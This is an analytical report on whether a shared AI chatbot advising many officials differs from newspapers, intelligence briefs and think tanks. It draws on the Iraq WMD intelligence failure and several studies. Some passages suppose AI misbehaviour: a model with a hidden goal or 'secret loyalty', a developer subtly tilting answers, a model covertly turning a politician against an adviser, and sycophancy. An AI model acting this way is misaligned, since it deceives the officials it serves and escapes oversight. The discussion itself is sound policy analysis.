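# Whether one AI model advising many officials differs from the sources they already share

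## How officials get their information, and where AI models now come in

Ministers, legislators, military commanders and senior civil servants decide on far more subjects than they can study themselves, so they work from material that other people prepare. Many of them use much of the same material. Hundreds of officials may read the same newspaper, and a foreign minister and a defence minister may bring the same intelligence assessment to a meeting. In this report, a shared source is any publication, product or person that many officials consult on the same question.

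In the last few years officials have added chatbots to their sources of information. These run on large language models, which Lambert (2025), in *Using self-hosted Large Language Models (LLMs) securely in Government*, describes as AI that understands and generates human-like text from patterns in vast amounts of writing. A handful of companies make the leading models, so officials who each think of the chatbot as their own assistant may all be consulting the same model. A common AI adviser is one model, or several models with very similar errors, that many officials consult separately. Some people think it is essentially the same as a newspaper that many officials read. Others think it differs in ways that affect who can influence governments and how they make mistakes.

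### The sources officials already share

Newspapers and wire services have the widest readership. Reporters write the copy and editors check it. Agencies such as Reuters and the Associated Press sell the same text to newsrooms around the world, so a minister who reads three papers may read one agency's account three times. The public sees it too, including the opposition and specialists who notice errors and write in to complain. Readers can't ask an article questions, and though a cabinet minister can call the editor, other readers still get the same edition.

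The President's Daily Brief, the summary of intelligence that the US president receives each working day, is the best-known shared source in American government. Its readers can already question it, and its content and form already change with the reader. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence oversees the brief. Analysts, traditionally most of them at the CIA, write short items, other agencies comment on the drafts, and editors review them several times. The president decides who else may read it, usually the vice-president and a small circle of cabinet members and advisers. An intelligence officer, called the briefer, explains the items to the reader in person, takes questions and refers the hard ones to the analysts for a later reply. Staff also adapt the brief to its reader. Barack Obama read his on a tablet, while Donald Trump in his first term preferred to hear it aloud,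 with charts.

A National Intelligence Estimate takes longer to produce and goes through more review. The National Intelligence Council, a body of senior analysts, drafts it on one large question, such as whether a country is building nuclear weapons. Every relevant intelligence agency then argues over the text, and the agency heads approve the final version. An agency that disagrees can put its dissent in the document, where the president, cabinet members and the intelligence committees of Congress can read it. The 2002 estimate on Iraq's weapons went through this process, and its main conclusions were still wrong. Readers can ask for a briefing, but the text doesn't change in response to their questions.

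Legislators have their own research services. The US Congressional Research Service and the UK House of Commons Library employ specialists who write non-partisan reports. Colleagues review these reports before release, and the public can now read them online. The same specialists also answer individual members' questions in confidence, so two members on opposite sides of a bill may consult the same expert and get different memos, each tailored to the question that member asked.

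Think tanks publish for everyone and hope that officials will read their work. Their own staff write it, and the checks range from formal outside review to a read-through by a colleague. Many think tanks have known political leanings or donors, which officials can allow for. Authors are usually willing, and often glad, to come in and answer questions.

The last source is the department's own briefing book, the folder of papers that a minister takes home or into a meeting. Civil servants draft each paper, more senior ones clear it, and the minister's private office decides what goes in and in what order. The minister writes questions in the margin or calls in the author. In Britain this work is close to the civil service's reason for existing. The Institute for Government's *Policy making in the era of artificial intelligence* notes that the Northcote-Trevelyan Report of 1854 called for permanent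 officers who would "advise, assist" ministers. A briefing book is partly drawn from the other sources, because the civil servants who write it have read the newspapers and the think tanks' work.

### What produces a chatbot's answer

A chatbot's answer comes out of several layers, and officials who use the same product share some of the layers and not others.

Training is the bottom one. A developer starts with a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers, and runs vast amounts of text through it, changing the numbers slightly each time so that the network gets better at predicting the next fragment of a word. The developer then trains it further on sample conversations and on ratings. People or other models compare answers, and the developer adjusts the numbers to favour the kind the raters preferred. Dunn (2026), in *The silent coup*, a New Statesman investigation of AI in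 British government, describes language models as built "not to calculate, but to convince". That is too strong, since raters also mark answers down for errors, but training on ratings does push models towards answers that people like. The finished numbers, called weights, are the same for everyone who uses that version of the model.

The company that runs the product, or the department that commissions it, can also write standing instructions that the model receives before every conversation and that the user normally never sees. These may set the tone, rule out some subjects or impose a house style. Departments want their own rules built into these tools. In its public record of Assist, a tool for government communications staff, the Cabinet Office promises that outputs automatically follow the profession's standards.

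Many products then search the web or the department's files for passages related to the question and paste the best matches into the model's input. The layout of a page affects whether the search finds it. Leary (2025), in *How AI-ready content can boost policy effectiveness*, tells colleagues in the UK business department that a chatbot is much more likely to find their information if they structure it well. Officials can also upload documents themselves.

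The model's input also includes the prompt, which is whatever the official types and often contains more than a question. *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government’s Decisions?*, a study by AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy group in Germany and Switzerland, looked at guidance and training for civil servants and found that much of it recommends adding context, such as which minister the answer is for. Some products also have a memory, which stores notes from earlier conversations and inserts them into later ones. The model uses all of this input to generate its answer one fragment at a time, picking each fragment from a set of likely continuations with some randomness. The same question can therefore get differently worded answers, whether two officials type it or one official types it twice.

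Unlike a newspaper, an AI model gives officials answers shaped partly by components they share and partly by ones particular to each official. Officials in different ministries who use the same model share its weights. If they also use the same departmental tool, they share its standing instructions and probably its document store. Each official has their own prompt and memory.

Officials can use AI in several ways, from pasting a document into a chat window to running a whole archive through a commercial model or having a statistical model map it. Turobov and Coyle (2026), in *AI archetypes for policy analysis*, tested four modes of use on 63 United Nations texts and found no technical criterion for choosing among them. They treat the choice as a governance decision because it shapes the evidence on which a government acts.

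### The four features in dispute

Interactivity means that readers can ask follow-up questions, raise objections and get answers, which they can't do with a printed page. The president's briefer and the researcher at the Commons Library both provide it.

Personalization means different officials get different content because of who they are or how they ask. One form is sycophancy, a model's tendency to fit its answers to the views the user seems to hold. Human advisers have the same weakness.

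An answer is opaque when the user or an outsider cannot tell what evidence, instructions or training produced it. Opacity comes in degrees. Most readers of an intelligence brief cannot see the raw reports behind an item, though somebody in the agency can. A chatbot user sees the prompt and sometimes the fetched documents, but rarely anything else that shaped the answer.

An AI model has a goal if it consistently steers outcomes in one direction across conversations, whether somebody put the goal there or it arose in training. A single biased answer is not enough. Think tanks also have goals, but they mostly state them openly. A model's goal is a secret loyalty if it serves a particular actor and stays hidden from users and auditors.

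### Who has the tools, and whose models they run on

Officials now commonly have access to AI models. In *Home Office*, a written answer to the UK Parliament in June, Jones (2026) stated that departments give officials, ministers and special advisers secure AI tools that have passed government checks. Dearden (2026), in *Department for Business and Trade*, gave nearly the same answer and named two of the tools, Microsoft Copilot and the in-house DBT Assist. The Scottish Government's *Use of large language models and ChatGPT in the public sector* confirms that all of its staff can use Copilot Chat. In the United States, according to *Pentagon boasts of using AI to write reports mandated by Congress* (2026), the Pentagon's chief technology officer claimed that the number of personnel using commercial AI tools through its GenAI.mil platform rose from 80,000 in December 2025 to 1.5 million in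 June 2026, out of a workforce of about 3.5 million.

Only a few companies supply the models that officials use. AlgorithmWatch gives OpenAI's ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot and Google's Gemini as examples of the general-purpose chatbots that governments use, and all three come from US firms. Governments' in-house tools also often run on another organisation's model. Redbox, a British assistant with over 6,000 users in summer 2025, ran on models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and the Swiss GovGPT runs on Meta's LLaMA. By October 2025 the British government was winding Redbox down, largely because departments could get Copilot for free. The Cabinet Office was moving to Google's Gemini, while the Ministry of Justice had bought ChatGPT licences for 2,500 staff. Officials therefore don't all rely on a single model, but their models come from a small group of suppliers, and governments switch among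 them a good deal. How much this differs in practice from one model advising everyone depends on how similar the models' errors are.

Figures on actual use are less reliable. Dunton (2026), in *People Survey 2025*, reports that 27% of respondents to the UK civil service's autumn 2025 staff survey said AI saved them at least an hour a week. The share was well above that in the departments that do the most policy work. HeadTopics' *Whitehall AI Survey Reveals Civil Servant Usage Amid Speechwriter Controversy* gives 57% for science and technology, 50% for the Treasury and 48% for the Foreign Office. These are people's own estimates, and the *Civil Service People Survey 2025* had a response rate of 59%. An earlier trial in twelve departments, which a minister described to the UK Parliament, found savings of 26 minutes a day. None of these figures show what officials used AI for, so tidying the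 minutes of a meeting with a chatbot counts the same as asking it which tax to raise.

### Drafting

The best-publicised figures concern AI-written text in government documents. On 2 December 2026 the Telegraph published a check of 260 policy documents that British departments had released over four months. The check used Pangram, a commercial program that estimates from style and phrasing whether an AI model wrote a passage. According to Infox.ru's *Telegraph* (2026), a Russian summary of the report, Pangram flagged 7% of the documents (about 18) as wholly or partly written by AI. One Ministry of Defence document scored 85%, and some from the foreign and environment ministries scored above 70%. AiF, another Russian outlet, identifies the defence document as a report of 30 October.

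Pollard told Parliament in April that defence ministry officials may use approved models to help draft policy and legislation, provided that officials finalise and approve the result (Pollard, 2026, *Ministry of Defence*). The ministry keeps no central record of AI use in policy documents and leaves individual staff to verify what the tools produce (Thomas, 2026, *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents*). Nobody can therefore check the 85% figure against central records.

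Pangram, the company behind the detector, claims a false-positive rate of 0.01%. Mint's *Is AI writing taking over Westminster?*, a reprint from The Economist, adds that University of Chicago researchers found a near-zero error rate on longer texts. If the company's claim holds for government prose, 260 human-written documents would produce about 0.03 false alarms, so chance errors cannot explain 18 flags. The detector may still miss some AI-drafted documents, since a person who rewrites a model's draft can hide its origin.

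The harder problem is that a flag concerns a paper's wording and doesn't show whether its ideas came from a model. Pangram marked a paper by the Labour MP Louise Haigh as mostly AI-written, and she replied that AI had done "version control". The group behind another flagged paper, a manifesto of nearly 70 pages, told The Economist that two people had drafted it independently and that one of them then used Claude to even out the voice. If that is true, the ideas were theirs, even though the detector was right about the words. An official could also discuss a policy with a chatbot for an hour, adopt its recommendation, write the memo by hand and score zero. The 7% measures only prose, so the share of those documents that rest on a model's advice could be higher or lower.

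*AI-written speeches are taking over politics*, an Economist article carried by Hindustan Times, attributes one in ten words of British parliamentary debate to AI. It reports that more than half of MPs barely use AI for speeches, while a minority use it heavily. Researchers at Edinburgh Napier University examined about 4,200 proposals submitted at Westminster and found AI-assisted passages in 243. None of the politicians had disclosed using AI.

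### Advice

The evidence on advice, where the model affects what the official thinks, consists mostly of single cases. The clearest is Karsten Wildberger, Germany's digital minister, who told the newspaper Die Zeit that he often spends one to two hours a day using AI chatbots, particularly Claude, to structure his thoughts. According to AlgorithmWatch's account of the interview, he gives the chatbot loose ideas, asks for a structure and two or three more ideas, thinks it over and repeats the process, usually four or five times. When AlgorithmWatch asked his ministry for the prompts, it replied that he had not used chatbots as minister.

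That reply bears on how to read the British denials. Tech.eu reports, from a freedom-of-information request, that neither the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, nor the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had used a chatbot for ministerial business since taking office in September 2025. Both use AI privately, and Narayan has used ChatGPT for "core research" and background. Perhaps they keep the two apart more strictly than Wildberger does. But a minister has one head, and "no official use" is compatible with a good deal of influence. Kendall's predecessor, Peter Kyle, did consult ChatGPT in office. The few prompts of his that became public include one asking why small British firms were slow to adopt AI, which is a request for policy analysis by any standard. (The government has refused wider requests of the kind.)

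AlgorithmWatch also cites the US tariffs of April 2025. Observers worked out the formula behind the rates and found that several chatbots offered the same one when asked how to fix trade deficits. AlgorithmWatch says a link between the chatbots and the tariffs can't be proved. The formula was roughly a country's trade surplus with the United States divided by its exports there, which is simple enough that an economist could have come up with it quickly without a chatbot.

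Official rules mostly address drafting. The Irish Times found that several Irish government departments forbid staff to generate official documents with AI. But the finance department allows it as an aid, and the public expenditure department allows it for background research. The enterprise department lists "supporting decision making" among its general uses, while telling staff to make their own value judgments and be open about significant use. Under such rules, a model may help shape a recommendation as long as a civil servant writes the memo.

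Officials who never use a chatbot may still read text written by one. Dunn, whose sources are mostly unnamed officials and advisers, reports that AI now summarises ministers' briefings. *Pentagon boasts of using AI to write reports mandated by Congress* recounts how the Pentagon's technology chief described loading papers into a model to produce an annual report that Congress requires. The members of Congress who receive that report are officials too. FE News' *Research Study Uncovers Extent of AI-Created Content in American News* (2025) describes a study, co-written by Pangram staff, that found AI text in 9.1% of 186,000 American newspaper articles. The share was only 1.7% at papers with a circulation above 100,000, but it was 4.5% in the opinion pages of the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal, mostly in pieces by guest contributors.

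## The case that a shared AI adviser is nothing new

People who think a common AI adviser changes little point out that officials already rely on many of the same sources. Very few officials reach a view on evidence that none of their colleagues has seen. Human advisers also have their own aims. A general usually wants a larger army, and a think tank wants to keep its donors. Governments have worked with such advisers for centuries and have more or less learned to allow for their aims. On this view, an AI model is one more shared source with faults, and officials will get to know its faults as they did those of human advisers.

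### A successor to print and bureaucracy

Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) make the argument most fully in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*. They see a large model as a way to access what other people have written, like print or internet search, and think it is a mistake to regard it as an intelligent agent. They also compare it to a market or a state bureaucracy, because it reorganises the information it draws on. A market price condenses what thousands of buyers and sellers know into one number, and a census category does something similar for a population. Both discard most of the detail, which makes them useful because nobody could handle all of it. A language model condenses an enormous body of text in the same lossy way. They write that someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier applicants and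 with the workers who rated the model's answers.

By the same reasoning, a minister who asks a model how other countries tax sugar gets a summary of what economists and health ministries have published. The department's own briefing paper would also be a summary, written by a civil servant from much the same sources.

The fear that everyone will end up thinking alike is old too. Farrell and colleagues recall that Max Weber dreaded the uniformity that bureaucracy would bring, while John Stuart Mill expected markets to acquaint people with other ways of life. They think models could push either way. Models are most accurate about situations that come up often in their training data and least accurate about rare or new ones, so they may well make uniformity worse. But people could also set several models with different perspectives to debate one another. (Hedden and Raghavan have written in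 defence of monoculture itself, in which many decision-makers use one algorithm.)

One example in the Science article involves officials but no AI. Before 2008, central banks followed the financial economy through a few key variables. These looked reassuring while trouble built up in the housing market, to which the banks paid little attention. Central bankers therefore already shared the kind of blind spot that some people fear a shared AI model would give many officials.

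Farrell and Shalizi have since extended the argument to government in *AI as Social Technology* (2026), where they expect officials to treat AI much as officials have treated statistics. Senior Chinese officials have long judged provincial administrators by figures such as economic growth, and the administrators have learned to manipulate the figures. If senior officials now ask a language model to assess their subordinates, the subordinates can arrange for the model to read flattering documents. Farrell and Shalizi's "own hesitant bet" is that bureaucracies using these models will be harder to control than critics fear or enthusiasts hope. This is a serious reply to the worry that one party could steer a whole government through its chatbot, because many others would be trying to influence the chatbot too.

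People who hold this view concede two points. A model may give officials very different answers depending on how each one words the question. And nobody can in practice find out what incoming information a model has filtered out, so officials will struggle to compensate for what they lose.

### Relying on the checks that governments already have

Narayanan and Kapoor put more weight on institutions. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they accept that AI may matter as much as electricity did. By "normal" they mean that its effects will arrive through slow changes in how organisations work, with people in control throughout. An organisation tries a new system on minor tasks before important ones, so a model that behaved badly would usually fail early. Narayanan and Kapoor count the rules and procedures that already surround consequential decisions as layers of protection against an AI that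 works against its users' intentions.

They also predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. They give little weight to experiments in which a model persuades people to give a £20 bonus to charity, because people give money to charity anyway. If a chatbot urged a minister to do something ruinous, the minister would have a career to lose and private office staff with reasons to object.

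This is less reassuring than it seems, because most advice doesn't ask officials to act against their own interests. A minister with no particular view on the licensing of veterinary medicines loses nothing by accepting the model's recommendation, and a shared AI adviser could sway hundreds of such decisions with ordinary powers of persuasion. The prediction also dates from April 2025, and models have improved a great deal since.

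The claim that adoption is slow is harder to judge. The growth in users that the Pentagon claims for its GenAI.mil platform looks fast. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that counting users exaggerates adoption. They cite an August 2024 survey in which 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but it took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Many of the people in the Pentagon's total may also use the platform very little. In any case, their analysis excludes military AI, and the military is one of the places where officials' shared sources have mattered most.

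Their own comparison of cars with social media suggests a deeper problem with the argument from existing checks. When a self-driving car hits somebody, investigators can usually tell whether the car was at fault, and the maker suffers if it was. With social media, nobody could say for certain which harms the product had caused, and regulators were slow to act. Advice to officials is much more like social media. A policy can fail because of bad luck, poor execution or a misleading brief, and it may take years to work out which. Institutions learn from mistakes they can trace, so the argument is weaker for advice to officials than it would be for cars.

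*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply from 2026, suggests that the essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. That may be so, but it isn't evidence against the essay. The more substantial concern in the reply is about superintelligent AI. The two sides have little common ground on this because Narayanan and Kapoor consider superintelligence, as people usually imagine it, incoherent.

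### Biased advisers and surviving democracies

Some people who work on AI safety argue that a shared AI adviser is nothing new by comparing models with technical advisers, the specialists politicians rely on for subjects they don't understand. These advisers' views often differ from those of the politicians they serve. Many exaggerate the threats in their own field, and some have political leanings that affect their recommendations. They have real influence, but very few are extraordinarily persuasive, and politicians are about as likely to trust them too little as too much. Democracies have coped with the resulting mistakes. A biased AI adviser would, on this comparison, cause more mistakes of the same kind.

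Those who draw the comparison would drop it if models became superhuman at persuasion or decision-making. They would also drop it if simple default choices led to catastrophe and events were so hard to follow that politicians had to defer completely, unable to understand an issue even after hearing rival advisers debate it. Otherwise they expect nothing very dramatic, though with low confidence. They also doubt that developers will leave models' answers unrestricted on the biggest questions, such as whether AI systems are conscious.

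Their opponents answer that a model wouldn't need to be a brilliant persuader. If it has helped an official for a year with budgets, speeches and legal questions, and has mostly been right, the official will tend to believe it on the one question where it is wrong or dishonest. It may also summarise the official's documents, and so affect which objections the official hears about. Few human advisers are both a trusted expert and a gatekeeper.

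The opponents also give two reasons why biased human advisers have done only limited damage. A single adviser had difficulty influencing many other decision-makers. Politicians also still did the important thinking themselves. They asked whether a claim was true and what the adviser stood to gain from it, and they talked to people who disagreed. The opponents think strong AI would change both conditions.

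The opponents have no single example when asked for a concrete catastrophe that only an AI adviser could cause. They expect a series of smaller decisions that do serious harm only in combination. In one of their illustrations, a model tries to turn a politician against a longtime human adviser. The model first casts suspicion on the adviser directly. Then the chief of staff mentions that the adviser has hardly been in the office, a think tank report criticizes the adviser's record, and constituents write in to demand what the adviser opposed. The politician sees several sources agreeing, but all of them trace back to AI.

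The two sides have different AI systems in mind. Opponents of the comparison imagine AI that outperforms people at every job they can do remotely and speeds up AI research a hundredfold. Those who favour the comparison agree that officials would be strongly tempted to defer to such a system on every question of strategy, but they say the cause would be its competence and that "persuasion" is the wrong word. The two sides therefore disagree less about today's models than it first appears, and much of their disagreement is about how soon officials will start to defer.

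However, the opponents' explanation of the past can be checked against the historical record. If it has always been hard for one biased human source to reach many decision-makers, there should be few cases where one did, but there is at least one very large case.

### Iraq: one informant, many reports

In 2004, after American forces had searched Iraq for weapons of mass destruction and found none, President George W. Bush appointed a commission, led by former senator Charles Robb and federal judge Laurence Silberman, to establish how the intelligence agencies had gone wrong. The Robb-Silberman Commission's *Case Study* of Iraq, published in March 2005, compares the National Intelligence Estimate of October 2002 with what inspectors established after the invasion. In the estimate, the agencies had wrongly judged that Iraq had biological weapons and mobile plants for making more, probably held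 chemical weapons, perhaps as much as 500 tonnes, and was rebuilding its nuclear programme.

Nearly all the evidence for the mobile plants came from one man, an Iraqi engineer in Germany whom the agencies code-named Curveball. German intelligence questioned him and largely kept the Americans away. It passed his account to the US Defense Department, which sent it to other agencies in about a hundred reports. The Robb-Silberman Commission found that the department's collectors had abdicated their duty to vet him, and that CIA analysts leaned on his story because it matched what they already believed. The October estimate included his story, and Secretary of State Colin Powell presented it to the United Nations Security Council in February 2003.

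By the time Powell addressed the Council, the claim about mobile plants seemed well supported. He said that an eyewitness had described them and that three other sources backed him up. The eyewitness was Curveball. One of the other three was an Iraqi major whom the Defense Intelligence Agency had officially discredited almost a year earlier. The agency had failed to make sure that analysts stopped using his information, and the intelligence agencies had no uniform rule requiring the recall of reports from sources found to be fabricators. Doubts about Curveball had also surfaced since October, but nobody passed them to Powell, who was trying to remove questionable material from his speech.

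The major had reached American intelligence through the Iraqi National Congress, an exile group under Ahmed Chalabi that openly wanted the United States to overthrow Saddam Hussein. The group took its defectors to newspapers as well as to the government. In 2004 the Knight Ridder newspapers reported on a letter in which the group had listed 108 press articles containing its information, published over about eight months. The letter also named officials at the Pentagon and in the vice-president's office as direct recipients of its information. An official could therefore read a defector's story in an intelligence report, see it again in a newspaper, hear it from a colleague, and reasonably suppose that three sources agreed.

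Reporters made the same mistake when they relied on officials to confirm the exiles' claims. The New York Times admitted in an editors' note in May 2004 that officials who favoured intervention had often eagerly confirmed what the exiles told its journalists, and that some of the officials now acknowledged having fallen for the exiles' misinformation. The exile group's overall influence is still disputed. The CIA's own postwar review judged that the group had minimal influence on the agencies' assessments, but the Senate Intelligence Committee concluded in 2006 that false information from people connected with it had supported key assessments.

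The President's Daily Brief made the support for claims about Iraq's weapons look even broader. Its items were too short to express much doubt, and its headlines expressed none. The Robb-Silberman Commission saw a limited selection of the briefs on the subject and found items that credited several sources without making clear that the information rested very heavily on one of them. Some items used material from a known fabricator months after the agencies had received a warning about him. Because the brief came every day, its readers saw the same claims repeatedly, which the commission said "left an impression of many corroborating reports" where very few sources existed. The commissioners told Bush directly that his briefings had overstated the case.

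Readers' questions also distorted the brief. When a senior official asked the briefer a follow-up question, the answer often went out as another item in the same format, and other officials read that too. One person's intense interest in a subject could therefore persuade everyone else that it was important. The brief's staff also tended to return to whatever had last caught the president's attention. A chatbot normally answers only the person who asks, so one official's questions would not distort what the others read.

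According to UPI (2005), Robb said in an interview after the commission reported that senior officials read the brief only to learn what would drive the president's schedule that day and to be ready for it. If he was right, some of the brief's influence came from each reader knowing that the president had seen the same page. Officials' private conversations with a chatbot, even the same one, wouldn't have that effect.

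Congress had no separate source of facts either. The White House (2005) quoted the commission's finding that the intelligence in the president's brief was not "markedly different" from what Congress had received in the October estimate. The brief was, if anything, more alarmist than the estimate. But the two branches, which are meant to check each other, had worked from largely the same material, and the administration could later cite this in its defence.

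Some of the error about Iraq's weapons had little to do with the channels that carried the intelligence. Iraq had used chemical weapons, had hidden a nuclear programme before the 1991 war and had deceived inspectors after it. Analysts everywhere knew this history, and other countries' intelligence services also believed that Iraq had banned weapons. The Robb-Silberman Commission considered this belief a reasonable starting hypothesis, but one that hardened into a presumption. Analysts came to want proof that the weapons did not exist, and they took Iraqi denials as signs of concealment. Without Curveball's reports, the assessment would have lost its claim about mobile biological weapons plants but kept most of its other claims.

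### Who disagreed, and how far it got

The case for continuity gets some support from the people in Washington who got parts of this right. The estimate's nuclear conclusion relied heavily on high-strength aluminium tubes that Iraq had tried to buy. Most agencies thought the tubes were for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Specialists at the Department of Energy, which runs America's nuclear weapons laboratories, thought they were probably for something else. The tubes were the same material and exact dimensions as those in rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996, and after the war inspectors concluded that rockets were the best explanation. The State Department's intelligence bureau went further and rejected the claim that Iraq was rebuilding a nuclear weapons programme. Air Force intelligence, which knew about drones, doubted that Iraq's were meant to spread germs.

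All three put their disagreement into the estimate, where members of Congress could read it before they voted on the war, but few did. The Washington Post later reported that no more than six senators had read past the summary. The Robb-Silberman Commission thought that the document discouraged them from reading further. At 90 pages, it was nearly twice the usual length, which suggested that a great deal of evidence supported the conclusions at the front. The phrase "most agencies believe" can also hide the fact that the agency in the minority knows more about the subject than the others. A senior CIA official complained to the commission that the FBI had the same vote as the Department of Energy.

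The press also carried dissent. Through the autumn of 2002, Knight Ridder's Washington reporters wrote about intelligence officers and diplomats who doubted the case for war. They relied more than their rivals did on sources below the top ranks. Their stories had little effect in Washington, where the company owned no newspaper.

All this supports the view that a system of shared sources can still produce disagreement, and that the disagreement can be good. It gives less reason to expect that anyone will listen. The episode also concerns beliefs more than the decision to invade. Bush had not asked the commission to examine how policymakers used the intelligence, and some policymakers would probably have favoured war whatever Curveball had said.

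### Two attempts to measure the effect

Iraq is a single case, and nobody can observe what would have happened without Curveball. Two studies come closer to measuring how a shared source affects people in public office.

*Trial by Internet* (Thompson and colleagues, 2022) reports a randomised trial on Irish judges. Law students wrote more than 150 Wikipedia articles about Irish Supreme Court decisions, and the researchers put a randomly chosen half of them online and held back the rest. Later judgments cited the decisions with an article over 20% more often than those without. Nearly all of the increase came from the High Court, which sits below the two appeal courts. The effect was strongest where the cited case supported the judge's argument. The researchers also compared the language of the judgments with that of the articles and found signs that the text itself had influenced how judges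 wrote.

The trial is strong evidence that a free public page written by unnamed students can affect the reasons judges give. It doesn't show that the pages changed who won any case. A judge who had already decided might have found a convenient precedent sooner, and barristers read Wikipedia too, so some of the influence may have come through their submissions. Even so, if a page that can't answer questions has an effect this large, it would be surprising if a chatbot that many judges consulted had none.

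Clinton and Enamorado (2014), in *The National News Media's Effect on Congress*, studied Fox News, a source with a recognisable slant. The channel began broadcasting in October 1996, and cable companies added it area by area, so for some years it was available in some congressional districts but not in others that were otherwise similar. House members whose districts gained the channel became less supportive of President Bill Clinton in their votes than comparable members whose districts had not. This is weaker evidence of cause than the Irish trial because cable companies did not choose their areas at random, although comparing similar members in similar districts removes some of the doubt.

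The result probably reflects the influence of voters more than of advice. Members of Congress could watch Fox in Washington whether or not people at home received it. The two groups differed in what their constituents could see, so members most likely adjusted their votes to what they expected those constituents to think. A chatbot that advises officials in private would have to influence them in some other way. Fox's conservative leanings were also common knowledge, so a member who disliked them could discount its broadcasts.

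### Where the reassurance runs out

The historical half of the argument is well supported. Officials have relied on the same sources for as long as there are records of the practice, and those sources do influence them. Someone can also use a shared source to advance their own purpose with many officials at once, as the Iraqi National Congress did with a handful of defectors and a list of journalists. An AI model is therefore not the only way to reach so many decision-makers from a single point.

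A shared AI adviser could be nothing new and still be a cause for worry. Governments have survived their shared sources, but survival is a very low standard. Farrell and Shalizi give the example of Maoist China, where provincial statistics exaggerated the harvests and the central authorities requisitioned grain based on those figures. More than 30 million people starved, and the government stayed in power. Farrell and colleagues also stress that print acquired editors and libel laws, and banking acquired deposit insurance, only because people inside and outside those trades made long, organised efforts to get them. These precedents suggest that checks on AI advisers are possible, but that people will have to build them.

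The Iraqi case also suggests that such checks depend on people doing separate work, since the dissenters had read the same headlines as everyone else in Washington. The Department of Energy disagreed about the tubes because its engineers knew centrifuges and had done their own analysis. Knight Ridder's reporters disagreed because they had talked to different people. A shared AI adviser leaves these checks in place as long as departments keep doing such work and use the model alongside it. If the engineers and the CIA's analysts had both taken their reading of the tubes from one model, the estimate might well have gone to Congress with no dissent on the tubes.

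## The case that a shared AI adviser is different, for worse or for better

People who think a shared AI adviser is different mostly fear that it will replace separate work, like the engineers' analysis of the aluminium tubes, without anyone noticing. They disagree about who would be to blame. Some think it could happen without anyone intending it. Others suspect the companies that make the models, or politicians with power over those companies, and a few suspect the models themselves. These worries should be assessed separately, because evidence that a model isn't scheming doesn't address the fear that it could cause harm unintentionally.

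### Agreement that looks independent

AlgorithmWatch describes how officials could go wrong together even if the model has no goal. If they prompt chatbots in similar ways, they may get similar answers, and what looks like consensus may only be the chatbots' answers converging. Spelled out, the argument has five steps:

1. Officials in several offices put the same question to one model, in similar words.
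2. Their answers share the model's mistakes and slant on that question.
3. Each official adopts much of the answer and presents it as their own view.
4. Whoever reads their papers assumes that several people reached that view separately.
5. The reader therefore becomes more confident than the evidence justifies.

The last two steps also occurred in the Iraq case, where readers counted one informant several times, so anything new about a shared AI adviser must arise in an earlier step. A minister may well recognise a newspaper's argument in a civil servant's memo, having read the same paper. A chatbot's answer can be harder to recognise because it has no byline and the official's colleagues have not seen it. Officials may also write similar prompts, since some of the guidance and training that AlgorithmWatch examined provides examples.

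The third step is the least certain. Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt (2026), in *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction*, distinguish delegating research from offloading a belief. An official who asks a model for the arguments on each side and then decides has only delegated the research, whereas one who believes something mainly because the model endorsed it has offloaded the belief, most fully if they later act on it and reason from it. The paper is conceptual and doesn't measure how often officials offload beliefs. Guingrich and colleagues also observe that most users rely on ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude, so an update to one of these could shift many people's beliefs in the same direction.

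*What happens when everyone asks the same consultant?*, an essay about the general public, also argues that two people who disagree can each move towards the other, but a user can hardly change the model, so most of the adjustment falls on the user. This is slightly too strong, because sycophantic models readily change their answers. But the change normally lasts only for that conversation, and the next official gets the original answer. By contrast, an economist at the finance ministry who persuades a colleague has changed what that colleague will tell other people.

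This argument depends on opacity, because it fails if the minister can see that four memos came from one model. Interactivity strengthens it, because a back-and-forth makes officials more likely to feel that the conclusion is their own. Personalization mostly weakens it. In one of AlgorithmWatch's tests, a model drafted replies to two German politicians' offices that had asked what the evidence on AI regulation supported. The reply to the centre-left office said the evidence favoured strong regulation, and the reply to the centre-right office said it favoured caution, each with medium confidence. The two emails also stated each office's worries, so the politicians' names may not have caused the reversal on their own. AlgorithmWatch ran only small-scale tests, and similar changes sometimes had no such effect. Where a model does behave like this, the two parties won't reach a false consensus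 with each other, but officials who serve the same party still might.

Another test gives better evidence of a shared error. AlgorithmWatch asked a model to rate the strength of an argument for nuclear power, changing only the organisation credited with it. The argument scored 0.78 when credited to an economic institute at ETH Zurich, but 0.58 when credited to the Swiss Energy Foundation, which normally opposes nuclear power. The model gave the lower score because the argument seemed implausible coming from that source. Many people would instead give extra weight to an opponent's concession. Officials who all used this model might adopt its odd rule of thumb, and checking their facts wouldn't reveal it. AlgorithmWatch wants safeguards that compare AI use across officials, because a reviewer who looks at one person's work can't see that everyone's answers have converged.

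AlgorithmWatch expressly sets aside the question of whether chatbots bring new problems into government, since bias and unclear influence have always been there. It asks whether the technology reproduces those problems or helps to fix them. Its work is therefore better evidence that a shared AI adviser could mislead a government than that it would do so in a new way.

### A developer with an interest

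Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman, writing for the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank in the United States, start from the ordinary work that congressional and agency staff now give to chatbots. When someone brainstorms policy options with ChatGPT, one option has to come first. When a member of Congress asks what the evidence shows, something has to select the facts. Their argument, in outline:

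1. Offices across the government use the same handful of models.
2. Somebody with control over a model has preferences about policy.
3. That party can tilt the model's answers slightly, through the order of options or the choice of facts.
4. No single answer looks wrong enough for an official to object.
5. Over thousands of decisions, the tilts add up to a great deal of influence.

Some arithmetic shows why the last step might hold. Suppose that advice shifts the probability of each of 10,000 decisions by one percentage point. If the advisers lean in random directions, their influence mostly cancels out, and the typical net effect is about one decision. If they all lean the same way, the net effect is about 100 decisions. Human advisers' leanings are not random, so the real contrast is smaller, but generals and treasury officials at least lean in different directions.

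The argument depends on someone having given the model a goal, and on officials being unable to see the resulting bias, since they would discount a bias they knew about. It doesn't depend on interactivity or personalization, because a model that gave every official the same paragraph could still bias them all. Newspaper owners have interests too, but anyone can buy the paper, and rival editors readily point out its slant.

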